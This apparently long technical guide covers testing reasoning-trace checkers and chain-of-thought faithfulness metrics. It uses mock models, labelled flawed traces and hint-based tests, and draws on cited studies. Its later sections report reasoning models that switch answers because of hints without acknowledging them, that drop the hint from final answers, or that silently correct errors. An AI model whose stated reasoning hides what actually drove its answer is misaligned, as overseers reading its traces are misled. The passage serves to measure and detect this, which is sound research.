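Many models now return their reasoning separately from the answer. In an old version of the AI SDK, the mock returned a single string of text. The current mock returns a list of content parts and a separate count of the tokens used for reasoning. NVIDIA's mock can return a response with "Final answer." in one field and the numbered steps in another. If the equation checker reads only the first field, it will find no equations and pass every trace from such a model, including those with false equations. A test whose mock puts everything in one string would never reveal this error.

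Sometimes the reasoning isn't available. UK AISI notes that OpenAI intends reasoning content in its Responses API to be opaque to clients. Inspect uses this API for GPT-5 and later models, and handles the reasoning in encrypted form. Other services return a summary. A checker can read a summary, but its verdict then applies only to the summary, which may leave out the step with the mistake. The developer should include one mock response with an empty reasoning field and another with a summary, and decide what the checker should report for each. For the empty field, "no verdict" is a better result than a pass.

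Streaming delivers a reply in pieces, so a checker that reads the trace as it arrives might receive "48 / 2 = 2" before the final "4" and flag a correct step. NVIDIA's mock would never expose this bug because it splits replies at spaces, so every number arrives whole. The AI SDK and Genkit let the tester choose the pieces, so she can test for the bug by splitting "24" between two of them.

Scripted text also tends to be tidier than real model output. A developer will usually type "48 / 2 = 24" on its own line, while a model may typeset a fraction, bold the result, or correct itself halfway through. It is hard to anticipate all these variations. Besides automated tests, Inspect Evals asks contributors to run an evaluation by hand on a few relevant samples, and its example command uses ten.

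### Tests written by coding agents

Developers increasingly leave writing tests to coding agents, which are language models that edit and run code with little supervision. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) studied how often these agents use mocks. They collected about 1.25 million commits, or saved sets of changes, made during 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects that contained configuration files for a coding agent. They attributed a commit to an agent if it listed the agent as an author or co-author. They counted a commit as adding a mock if it added a new name containing a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake" to a test file.

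Agents made 11,035 commits that changed tests, and 36% of these added mocks, compared with 26% of all other commits that changed tests. The project with the most such commits by agents was promptfoo, a tool for testing applications built on language models, where 148 of the agents' 232 test commits added mocks.

Part of the ten-point gap may reflect which projects use agents most. When Hora and Robbes compared agents with other authors inside the same project, the difference was smaller. In projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for other authors, which they classed as a small effect. In projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the shares were 27% and 24%, and the effect was negligible. The method also identifies agents by names and signatures, so it counts an agent's work as human if the agent left no trace in the commit. A manual check confirmed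 94 of 100 commits that the method had counted as adding mocks.

The study counts mocks and doesn't show that the agents' tests miss more defects. Hora and Robbes suggest only that tests with mocks may be easier to generate and less effective at checking real interactions. For a checker that calls a judge, a mock is often the right choice, so a high count isn't a bad sign in itself. Looking at whether the tests check the prompts is more useful. Hora and Robbes recommend putting guidance on mocking in the agents' configuration files. A developer could add a rule there that every test with a mock judge must compare the steps sent to the judge with the steps in the trace.

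## Making and labelling the reasoning traces

A mock judge tests the code around the judge. To test whether the whole checker gives the right verdicts, the developer needs labelled reasoning traces. She can write them by hand, corrupt sound traces with a program or a language model, or collect a model's own solutions and label them.

| Source | Cost | Realism | Certainty of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
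| Written by hand | a person's time for every trace | limited to errors the writer thinks of | high for short problems |
| Corrupted by a rule | almost nothing once the program exists | low, because the errors come from a fixed list | highest, if the program proves each error |
| Corrupted by a language model | a few model calls per trace | reads naturally, but somebody ordered the error | depends on whether the model did as told |
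| Sampled from a model, then labelled | a model call plus the labelling | highest | depends on the labeller |

Writing traces by hand works for a small number of awkward cases, such as the trace in which a false equation is stated and then rejected. The developer can check a three-line trace about apples at a glance, but she needs one of the other sources for long problems or thousands of traces.

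### Corrupting a trace by rule

In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) make flawed traces in formal logic. They use a prover, a program that can compute which statements follow from others, to prove where the first error in each trace is.

The program first builds a correct chain of steps. It starts from the conclusion, picks a rule that would lead to it, and works backwards to the starting facts, while the prover checks each step. The program then corrupts one step in the middle, using an error that fits the rule in that step, and recomputes all the later steps as if the corrupted conclusion were true. Finally, the prover tests whether the corrupted step is invalid.

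Suppose, for example, that A is true and that exactly one statement is true in each of the pairs A and B, B and C, and C and D.

| Step | Correct chain | Corrupted chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is true, so B is false | A is true, so B is false |
| 2 | B is false, so C is true | B is false, so C is false |
| 3 | C is true, so D is false | C is false, so D is true |

In step 2 of the corrupted chain, the program treated "exactly one" as "both or neither", which is one of Chi and Wang's 11 error types. Step 3 applies its rule correctly to a false premise. If the program had not recomputed step 3, it would still begin "C is true" and contradict the line above. A checker could then flag the trace because of the contradiction without detecting the error in step 2.

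The label is certain for two reasons. Everything before step 2 comes unchanged from a chain that the prover has verified, so there is no earlier error. The prover also confirms that "C is false" does not follow from the facts, the rules and step 1.

The second check matters because a corrupted step can turn out to be right. Suppose one rule is that at least one of P and Q is true, P is true, and the program wrongly concludes that Q is true as well. If another rule is that P implies Q, the conclusion follows anyway, so the program discards the trace.

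Some reasoning errors still lead to a true conclusion, for example using a rule backwards or relying on a fact before the chain has established it. For these, Chi and Wang check the direction of the rule and the order of the steps instead. In one of their examples, a seven-step chain about a baker named Monkey Buns, the flawed version leaves out a step that a later step needs but still reaches the correct conclusion.

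The proof covers only the symbols, and most checkers read prose. Chi and Wang therefore translate both chains into ordinary language, with the same names and background story, so that the two differ mainly in their reasoning. The translation can make a label wrong. In one background story, Monkey Buns grew up in a family bakery, but the correct chain uses the premise that no one in his family ever ran a bakery. A checker given the story would have good reason to flag this trace, even though it is labelled sound. Reading a sample of the translations would help catch such errors.

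The same method works for the apples problem. The program can store the problem as two formulas, left = 48 / 2 and total = left + 10. It can then corrupt the result of the first step, writing 48 / 2 = 26 and a total of 36, or corrupt the operation, writing 48 − 2 = 46 and a total of 56. Neither 26 nor 46 follows from the formulas, so the two labels are equally certain, but only the first trace contains a false equation. A developer who corrupts only results will repeat the circular test described earlier, however carefully she proves her labels. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their own templates may not cover the range of errors that models make.

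The position of the first error is worth storing along with the label, because a checker that flags the right trace but picks the wrong step may just have been lucky. When Chi and Wang tested five models on 100 of their traces, GPT-5 classified 86.6% of the steps correctly but found the first error in only 57.5% of the traces. Gemini 3.1, the best of the five, scored 94.1% and 82.5%.

### Errors written by a language model

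In law or medicine, no prover can compute what follows from a typical step, so researchers often ask a language model to write the errors. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *VersaPRM* for college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a solution labelled "correct", along with two error types drawn at random from a list of five, and asked it to choose a step and replace it with a believable error. This produced 73,829 wrong steps.

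The model produced 73,829 steps that were supposed to be wrong, but Zeng and colleagues describe no check on them, so each label depends on the model having followed its instructions. It might have replaced a true statement with another true statement. The original solution might also have already contained an error, which would make the label "flawed" right but the labelled position wrong. The model writes only the replacement step, so a tester who wants a complete trace still has to make the later steps consistent with it.

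Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) put much more work into the labels for *MedPRMBench*, a benchmark of medical reasoning. Three language models took turns writing 14 types of error, such as altering a dose or removing a safety check. A program then compared the text before and after each edit and corrected the record of which steps had changed. This catches a model that reports changing step 4 when it changed step 5. The comparison can't determine whether the change made the step wrong, so 86 physicians reviewed the 14,982 candidates.

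In a sample of 5,763 steps that two physicians had labelled independently, they gave the same label 84.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.69. Oddly, the benchmark includes a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and it excludes 1,600 candidates whose corrections failed this vote. Some of those may have been cases where a physician noticed something the models had missed, and such cases would be useful in a test.

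The review improved the labels, judging by how the same medical checker performed when Zheng and colleagues trained it on reviewed and on unreviewed data. Using reviewed data increased the share of wrong steps it caught from 70.1% to 76.7% and lowered the share of correct traces on which it raised a false alarm from 5.6% to 2.1%.

### Traces sampled from a model

Any model that makes mistakes can supply natural errors, but they have to be found. For the main part of VersaPRM's data, a small Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each question. The larger Llama model, which later also wrote the inserted errors, looked for the first bad step in each solution. It labelled 36,935 traces as sound and 47,163 as flawed.

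Zeng and colleagues checked 90 of these labels by hand and agreed with 83% of the "sound" labels and 70% of the "flawed" ones. If their judgements were right, and if the disagreements were about whether a trace contained an error at all, a perfect checker would score a specificity of 83% and a sensitivity of 70% on this data. A developer who didn't know about the labelling errors might try to fix a checker that already worked correctly.

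The labelling model also relied heavily on its prompt, which defined good and bad steps and included the correct answer to the question. When Zeng and colleagues removed the definitions and the answer, agreement on the traces with "sound" labels fell from 83% to 7%. Human labels aren't perfect either. Zeng and colleagues put the accuracy of PRM800K, a large human-labelled set of mathematical solutions, at around 80%, although they base this on a GitHub discussion.

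For a test set, a few dozen sampled traces that someone has read carefully are probably more useful than thousands with doubtful labels. Sampled traces also include errors the model made without being told to, and a checker that scores well on deliberately inserted errors may not do as well on those.

The source of the sound reasoning can affect the results. In *MedPRMBench*, the trained checker caught 81.3% of the wrong steps in reasoning that experts had originally written, but 69.1% of those in reasoning that came from models. The questions also differed, so writing style may not fully explain the gap. Using more than one source at least lets testers see such differences.

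### Sound traces in unfamiliar forms

Developers tend to put their effort into the flawed traces and write all the sound ones in the same standard layout. A checker can then score well by accepting any trace in that layout. *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) describes an experiment designed to detect this.

The reasoning traces were solutions to equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The standard solution subtracts 2x from both sides to get 2x + 7 = −5, then 2x = −12, and finally x = −6. An unusual but valid solution first doubles both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, then 4x = −24, and again x = −6. Other unusual solutions added the same term to both sides or squared both sides. Squaring can introduce false solutions, so those traces also included a check of each candidate in the original equation. An exact-arithmetic program produced and checked all the labels.

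Each layout came in three types. In T1 traces, every step is valid. T2 traces contain an error that leads to a wrong answer. T3 traces also contain an error, but Mazdarani and Toxtli restored the correct answer at the end, so a trace might go from 2x = −10 to x = −6. A checker that tests only the final answer will pass T3 traces.

Three open-weight models judged 360 traces of each type in each layout:

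| Model | Standard T1 passed | Unusual T1 passed | Unusual T2 flagged | Unusual T3 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.3% | 24.4% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.9% | 16.1% | 68.1% | 73.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 92.2% | 14.7% | 91.4% | 84.2% |

The last two columns are misleading without the second. GPT-OSS flagged about 72% of the flawed traces in unusual layouts, but it also rejected 75.6% of the sound traces in those layouts, so its flags were no evidence of an error. A test set without unusual sound traces would not have revealed this.

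The exact rates call for some caution because Mazdarani and Toxtli counted a badly formatted reply as a wrong verdict. They also don't give separate results for each kind of detour, so the models may have done better on doubling than on squaring. The models are fairly small, and the experiment covers only linear equations.

Extra training reduced false rejections but could also lead a model to accept flawed traces. After one kind of fine-tuning, and with a majority vote over seven replies, Phi-4-Reasoning accepted every trace in both layouts, including the flawed ones. It would have had a perfect score if tested only on T1 traces.

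### Equivalent answers

Answer matchers have a similar weakness and can reject correct answers written in an unexpected notation. *TinyV* (2025) lists the differences that can cause this, such as the spacing in "f(x)=2x", or ∞ where the reference answer has +∞. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a simple matcher rejected f(x) = 2x because the model had put it in a box.

Better matchers convert both answers to a common form before comparing them, which solves the easy cases. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) notes that Math-Verify, one such matcher, can still make mistakes on non-standard formatting and on problems with several answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule-based matchers on a DeepSeek model's solutions and found correct answers among those they rejected.

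*General-Reasoner* (2025), which covers many subjects besides mathematics, reports the worst figures. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash judged correct, a matcher built on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2%, while a trained model accepted 78.7%. Lists and text answers were the hardest to match, and some multiple-choice answers gave the text of an option instead of its letter. Gemini may have wrongly judged some of the rejected answers correct, but such mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

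A language-model judge is more flexible, and sometimes too flexible. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, the model o3 gave credit for sets of answers that were only partly correct. A tester who adds equivalent answers to her test set should therefore also add some incomplete ones, such as one solution of an equation that has two.

### Several kinds of error

A checker's sensitivity can vary widely between types of error. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning about the morality of pictured scenes. They started with sound traces and edited one important sentence in each. For a contradiction, they reversed the sentence's claim, and for an omission, they deleted the sentence and smoothed over the gap. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the text. A language model then checked that each trace contained the intended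 error and no other. Two people reviewed a sample of 120 traces and found the intended error in 95.8%.

Park and colleagues ran a verifier model five times on each of 50 traces per error type. It caught the contradictions in every call and the hallucinations in 95.6% of calls, but the omissions in only 28.4%. It caught 42% of the omissions in at least one of the five calls.

Calling the model more often would not have helped much, because the verifier seems to have been consistently unable to detect certain omissions. It missed 29 of the 50 in all five calls and caught the other 21 in about two-thirds of its calls. If every omission had had the same 28.4% chance of detection in each call, independently of the other calls, the verifier would have caught about 81% of them at least once. Human participants in the same study also had trouble with omissions, noticing 39% of them compared with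 69% of the contradictions.

Changing the prompt made a bigger difference. A judge caught 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when given definitions of the three error types. It wrongly flagged 20% of the sound traces in both cases. Telling it to look for missing premises raised detection to 90%, but false rejections rose to 50%. Park and colleagues point out that this kind of prompting helps only an operator who already suspects what the error is.

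*MedPRMBench* shows a similar pattern in a checker trained for the task, which caught 97.5% of the altered numbers but only 53.4% of the missing prerequisites. Testing it only on altered numbers would have greatly overstated its ability to catch errors.

Omissions are also the hardest errors to label, because all reasoning leaves something out. The trace "48 / 2 = 24, so the shop ends up with 34 apples" skips the addition, but most readers can fill it in. The developer has to decide whether such a trace counts as flawed and write down the rule. Redundant steps raise a similar question. Chi and Wang count a needlessly repeated step as an error, while the labelling instructions for VersaPRM allow it. Under a definition that calls a trace sound whenever all its steps are justified, the repetition is harmless. Testers who borrow labelled traces should check such definitions first, because their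 checker may fail if it follows a different one.

### Deriving new traces from old ones

Once the developer has a few reliably labelled traces, she can make more by changing them in ways that have a known effect on the label. Some changes must not change the verdict, as in the metamorphic relations described earlier.

The simplest change is rewording, such as turning "48 / 2 = 24, 24 + 10 = 34" into "Half of 48 is 24, and ten more makes 34". Renaming a variable should also make no difference, so "r = 48 / 2 = 24, r + 10 = 34" can become "n = 48 / 2 = 24, n + 10 = 34", as long as the new name doesn't already have another meaning in the trace.

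Reordering takes more care. The developer can't swap the two usual steps, because the addition uses the 24 from the division. A longer solution allows a swap: 48 / 2 = 24 apples sold, 48 + 10 = 58 apples in total, 58 − 24 = 34 left. Neither of the first two steps uses the other's result, so she can put them in either order. But halving the total after adding the 10 gives 48 + 10 = 58 and 58 / 2 = 29, which is flawed, although both equations are true.

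All these changes apply to flawed traces as well.

Other changes must turn a sound trace into a flawed one. The developer can alter a result, use the wrong operation or leave out a necessary step. She still has to confirm that the new trace is wrong, for the same reason that Chi and Wang use a prover. For instance, replacing 48 / 2 with 48 − 24 changes the operation, but the step remains correct because selling half of 48 apples removes 24. A program that swapped operations and labelled every new trace "flawed" would mislabel this one.

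She can also change the problem and leave the trace unchanged. If the shop sells a quarter of its apples instead of half, the answer becomes 46, and the trace that ends in 34 is now flawed. The same trace then appears in the set twice with opposite labels. A checker that doesn't use the problem text, like the equation checker, will get one of them wrong.

Derived traces take little work to make, so it is easy to end up with too many of one kind. Fifty rewordings of "48 / 2 = 26" can show whether the checker handles different wording, but they all contain the same error. It is better to report sensitivity separately for each type of error.

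### A minimal set

The 13 traces below cover the main types for the apple problem. The answer matcher in the last column reads only digits. The equation checker catches two of the eight flawed traces and the answer matcher catches six, and each rejects one of the five sound traces. As before, these rates depend on the mix of traces, so the individual rows are more informative. For example, the trace with the invented crate passes both checkers, so combining them would not catch it.

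| Type | Trace | Label | Equation checker | Answer matcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48 / 2 = 24, 24 + 10 = 34 | sound | passes | passes |
| Reworded | Half of 48 is 24, and ten more makes 34 | sound | passes | passes |
| Unusual route | 48 + 10 = 58, 48 / 2 = 24, 58 − 24 = 34 | sound | passes | passes |
| Self-correction | 48 / 2 = 26 cannot be right, because 26 × 2 = 52. 48 / 2 = 24, 24 + 10 = 34 | sound | flags | passes |
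| Answer in another notation | 48 / 2 = 24, 24 + 10 = 34, so thirty-four | sound | passes | flags |
| Wrong result, carried through | 48 / 2 = 26, 26 + 10 = 36 | flawed | flags | flags |
| Wrong result, reworded | Half of 48 is 26, and ten more makes 36 | flawed | passes | flags |
| Wrong result, right answer | 48 / 2 = 26, 24 + 10 = 34 | flawed | flags | passes |
| Wrong operation | 48 − 2 = 46, 46 + 10 = 56 | flawed | passes | flags |
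| Omission | 48 / 2 = 24, so the shop has 24 | flawed | passes | flags |
| Contradiction | 48 / 2 = 24, 26 + 10 = 36 | flawed | passes | flags |
| Changed problem (sells a quarter) | 48 / 2 = 24, 24 + 10 = 34 | flawed | passes | flags |
| Invented premise, right answer | The shop sells one crate of 24. 48 − 24 = 24, 24 + 10 = 34 | flawed | passes | passes |

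## Mock models for tests of whether stated reasoning was used

A model can write a sound trace without using it to reach its answer. The trace "48 / 2 = 24, 24 + 10 = 34" is sound even if the model recalled the answer from its training data and didn't use the steps. A checker can't detect this by reading the trace, so a faithfulness test changes something and runs the model again. A mock for such a test therefore has to replace the model itself.

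Most of these tests either change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, or add a hint to the question and check the reasoning for a mention of the hint.

### Changing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues used the four changes introduced earlier: truncation, inserted mistakes, filler and paraphrase.

The researchers truncated a trace by cutting it off after a given sentence and asking for the answer immediately. When they inserted a mistake instead, as in the television example, they had the model under test write the rest. If the answer stays the same in either case, the model may have reached it before writing the reasoning.

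In the filler test, a row of dots replaced the whole trace. Dots give the model extra computing time but no content, so if they improved its accuracy, the benefit of reasoning might come from the time alone. In the paraphrase test, a language model reworded the beginning of the trace without seeing the question, and the model under test continued from there. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the original wording carried information that human readers would miss. Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginning because the last steps almost always state the answer, which the model could copy.

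A simpler version of each of the four tests checks only whether the answer changes. A change counts as evidence of faithfulness if the reasoning was truncated, given a mistake or replaced with filler, but as evidence against faithfulness if it was paraphrased.

### Why a stub cannot replace the model

A stub with one fixed answer looks like a model that ignores its reasoning. A scripted stub could return 34 for the original trace and 36 for the edited one, but the tester has decided that result in advance, and the test will pass even if the edited trace never reaches the model. Such a script can still test the code that counts changed answers. Recorded responses cover only the edits the tester made when recording them.

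### Three fakes

The tester needs mock models that respond to the reasoning trace in known ways. For the apples problem, each mock model must be able to continue an unfinished trace and give an answer.

The follower answers with the last number in the trace, or with 0 if the trace contains no number. When asked to continue, it adds 10 to the last number.

The look-up finds the problem in a table and answers 34. It can continue a trace as the follower does, but its answer doesn't depend on the result.

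The repairer works like the follower, except that it first recomputes every equation and corrects any false result.

| Change | Trace given to the fake | Follower | Look-up | Repairer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 / 2 = 24, 24 + 10 = 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Truncation | 48 / 2 = 24 | 24 | 34 | 24 |
| False result | 48 / 2 = 26, then continue | 36 | 34 | 34 |
| Wrong operation | 48 − 2 = 46, then continue | 56 | 34 | 56 |
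| Paraphrase | Half of 48 is 24, then continue | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Filler | ... | 0 | 34 | 0 |

The table can expose bugs in the test's own code. If the code sends the original trace instead of the edited one, the follower will answer 34 in every row, and so will any real model that uses its reasoning. If the code lets the model finish the truncated trace before answering, the follower will give the same wrong answer in the truncation row. The look-up can't reveal either bug, because it answers 34 anyway.

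The result in the paraphrase row depends on the wording. If the paraphrase is "24 is half of 48", the follower takes 48, continues with 48 + 10 = 58, and answers 58. The paraphrase test would correctly count this against the follower, because the follower relies on word order as well as meaning.

### When the model repairs the mistake

A test that inserts only false results can distinguish the follower from the look-up, but not the look-up from the repairer, even though the repairer computes its answers from the trace. The test relies on the assumption that a model that uses its reasoning will carry a mistake through to its answer. A tester who built only the follower and the look-up would have no reason to question this assumption, because both mock models fit it.

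Real models sometimes behave like the repairer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe traces in which a model miscalculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 in a later step without mentioning the change. They call this silent error correction and count it as unfaithful, because a reader who followed the written steps would not reach the model's answer. But they add that the answer may still depend on the reasoning, since the faulty step can help the model reach it.

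I think the repairer's edited trace is unfaithful in this sense, because it contains 26 but the repairer used 24. But the tester usually wants to know about the original trace, which the repairer did use. The inserted mistake makes the repairer correct an error, which it never had to do with the original.

A tester can reduce this problem by combining interventions. In the table, truncation, filler and the wrong operation all distinguish the repairer from the look-up. The wrong operation does so because 48 − 2 = 46 is a true equation, so the repairer does not correct it. The tester should also read how the model continued the trace. A model that writes "48 / 2 is 24, not 26" has openly used the trace and corrected it, but a test that compares only final answers will record no change.

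Conversely, suppose the look-up had no table and instead computed 48 / 2 + 10 from the problem, then wrote out those two steps. Its trace would describe the calculation correctly, yet every answer in its column would still be 34. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the answer is settled can be faithful. The interventions measure whether the answer depends on the written trace, which is not quite the same as whether the trace describes how the model reached it.

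### Results from a real model

Lanham and colleagues ran their tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. When they truncated the trace or inserted a mistake, they plotted how often the answer stayed the same against where in the trace they made the edit, and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 would mean the answer never changed.

The results varied widely between tasks. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the area was 0.44 for truncation and 0.52 for mistakes. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, it was 0.02 and 0.07. This is likely because the model didn't need to reason to answer the science questions. It got 96% of them right with or without a trace, while a trace raised its accuracy on AQuA from 28% to 43%.

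Mistakes changed answers more than truncation did on all eight tasks, which suggests that this model did not often repair mistakes. But the model also wrote a new ending after each mistake, which can change the answer by chance. Having the model rewrite the ending from the same point, with no mistake inserted, would help control for this. The model dates from 2023, and newer models that check their own work might behave more like the repairer.

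The main limitation, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge, is that they had no separate way to find out how the model really reasoned. With a mock model, the tester knows this from the code, but the mock is much simpler than a real model. Testers can also edit a real model so that they know the reason for its answer.

### Two edited models with the same answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built a benchmark on this idea. They edit a model to make two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, they insert the fact that Rihanna is a researcher into one version and the fact that she is a lawyer into the other. Both versions should answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful to the first version but not to the second.

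A good faithfulness metric should therefore give a model's own explanation a higher score than the other model's. Zaman and Srivastava call the share of cases in which it does so causal diagnosticity:

D(F) = (1/n) × Σ 1[F(eᵢ, M) > F(e′ᵢ, M)]

M is the edited model, eᵢ is its own explanation for question i, e′ᵢ is the other model's explanation, F is the metric's score, and n is the number of questions. The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

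For example, the metric could be the filler test, scored by how much the probability of the answer changes when dots replace the explanation. Suppose the researcher version gives "no" a probability of 95% with its own explanation, 90% with the lawyer explanation, and 80% with dots in place of either. Its own explanation then scores 0.15 and the lawyer explanation scores 0.10, so the metric gets this pair right.

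The benchmark has four tasks:

| Task | Question and shared answer | One model's reason | The other model's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? No | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to what? France | Both cities are capitals | Each city is in its country |
| Object counting | How many of countertop, grape and kiwifruit are fruits? Two | Grape and kiwifruit are | Countertop and kiwifruit are |
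| Multi-step reasoning | Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar? Yes | Khan had seven children and Caesar three | Khan had eleven children and Caesar three |

In the main experiments, the "edit" was a new fact placed in the prompt with an instruction to use it, so the model's parameters stayed the same. Zaman and Srivastava also wrote the explanations to fit the edits instead of using explanations generated by the models.

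They tested seven metrics on two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The metrics included Lanham and colleagues' four interventions and CC-SHAP, which compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. The table gives each metric's lowest and highest scores across the eight combinations of task and model when the reasoning came before the answer.

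| Metric | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.286 | 0.752 |
| Filler | 0.266 | 0.824 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.405 | 0.599 |
| Paraphrase | 0.509 | 0.609 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.318 | 0.939 |

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that no metric beat the random baseline of 0.50 on every task and model. This is true only if beating the baseline requires a statistically significant margin. The Paraphrase metric scored above 0.50 in all eight combinations of task and model, but the margin was significant in only five.

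On fact-checking, the filler test scored 0.824 with Qwen and 0.280 with Gemma. The Gemma score is worse than guessing, because the metric ranked the wrong explanation higher in most pairs. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that damaged text may disrupt a model's output simply because it is unlike the model's training text.

The difference between the two models may also be due to instruction tuning rather than model family. The Gemma model was tuned to follow instructions, while the Qwen model in the main experiments was a base model. In a separate comparison of model sizes, Zaman and Srivastava ran the filler test on the instruction-tuned Qwen of the same size and got a score of 0.299 on fact-checking, close to Gemma's. A metric validated on one version of a model may therefore not work on another.

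A control can help separate the effect of a specific change from the effect of general damage. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used one when intervening on the model's internals rather than its text. They identified internal features active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Removing these shared features greatly lowered the probability of the answer, while removing the same number of randomly chosen other features had almost no effect. A text-based test could similarly compare removing a relevant step with removing an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

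### The benchmark's own assumptions

The benchmark is also a test with labels, so it can be wrong in the same ways as the tests it judges.

One problem is that the formula counts ties as failures, because the model's own explanation must score strictly higher. Ties are rare for metrics that measure a change in probability, but very common for binary metrics, which can only output "faithful" or "unfaithful". If a share t of the pairs are tied and the metric orders the rest at random, it will score (1 − t)/2 on average. With 90% ties, chance level is therefore 0.05 instead of 0.50.

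This makes the results for binary metrics hard to interpret. On fact-checking with Qwen, the filler test scored 0.824 when it measured probabilities and 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed. Zaman and Srivastava take such gaps as evidence that continuous metrics are better at distinguishing the explanations. That may be true, but a metric that ties on 98.4% of pairs and is right half the time on the rest, as it would be by chance, could also score 0.008. Counting each tie as half a success would restore 0.50 as the chance level.

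The follower and the look-up show how easily ties arise. A follower adapted to the Rihanna question would answer "no" with either explanation and change its answer when dots replaced the explanation, so a binary filler test would rate both explanations faithful. With a look-up, the test would rate both unfaithful. Diagnosticity would be 0 in both cases, even though the filler test had correctly detected whether each mock model used the text it was given. The benchmark requires a metric to identify which model an explanation belongs to, and these interventions were not designed to do that.

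Another assumption is that the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by comparing the probabilities the edited model assigned to the explanations in each pair, since a model should assign a higher probability to its own explanation. It did so for nearly all pairs on fact-checking, but for fewer than half on the analogy task. They suggest this was because the edits conflicted with widely known facts, such as which city is the capital of France. If many of the labels on this task are the wrong way round, a good metric could score below 0.50. But the check is indirect, because wording and length also affect a sentence's probability.

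The source of the explanations also affects the scores, which were generally lower when Zaman and Srivastava replaced their own explanations with ones generated by Qwen. On fact-checking, the filler test's score fell from 0.824 to 0.475. They still recommend the synthetic explanations as a strong alternative, partly because the two sets of scores correlated at 0.90 to 0.99.

Those correlations are less reassuring than they look, because two of the metrics were binary and scored close to zero with both kinds of explanation. That is enough to produce a high correlation whatever the other metrics' scores are. Recalculating from the published scores without those two metrics gives −0.40 for fact-checking, 0.84 for analogy, 0.15 for object counting and 0.13 for multi-step reasoning. These figures are very rough, with only six scores per task, but outside the analogy task they give little reason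 to expect a metric's ranking on synthetic explanations to carry over to a model's own.

### Adding a hint

Hint-based tests change the question rather than the reasoning. The tester asks the question normally, then again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the tester counts it as influenced and checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

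In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases that Young could assess from the text. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged a hint about a leaked answer key in 79.4% of cases, a professor's opinion in 53.9%, and a claim about their own previous answer in 35.5%. Young suggests that training may encourage models to point out rule-breaking, while deferring to others may conflict with how they were trained to present their reasoning.

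The result depends heavily on which text the checker reads. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this gap as suppression, but a final answer is often just a short summary, and omitting the hint from it doesn't show an intention to hide it. It therefore helps to include a mock response that mentions the hint in its reasoning field but not in its answer field.

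### How the classifier changes the rate

In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. Young later reported 74.8% for the same model. Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have changed between the studies, but the studies also used different methods to decide what counts as an acknowledgement.

To measure the effect of this last factor, Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. A set of 38 text patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. A pipeline that used the patterns first, and then sent the remaining traces to a panel of three language models, found one in 82.6%. The Sonnet judge's figure was 69.7%. (The published results for the patterns by type of hint imply an overall rate of about 82%, so the 74.4% may be wrong. The comparison between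 the pipeline and the judge doesn't depend on it.)

The pipeline and the judge disagreed most about the professor hint, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.06. The pipeline found acknowledgements in 97.3% of cases and the judge in 53.9%. In 883 cases only the pipeline found one, and in 2 cases only the judge did.

Young attributes this disagreement to reasoning traces that mention the professor's answer, then analyse the problem and claim to have reached the same answer independently. The patterns detect mentions of the hint, while the judge checks whether the trace says the hint was a reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible. The judge's stricter reading seems better here, because the claim of independence is doubtful when the model gave a different answer without the hint.

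Two checkers can also report similar overall rates but disagree on individual traces. For hints about an automatic grader, the pipeline found acknowledgements in 80.6% of cases and the judge in 77.7%, but they gave different verdicts on 543 of the 2,829 traces, or 19%.

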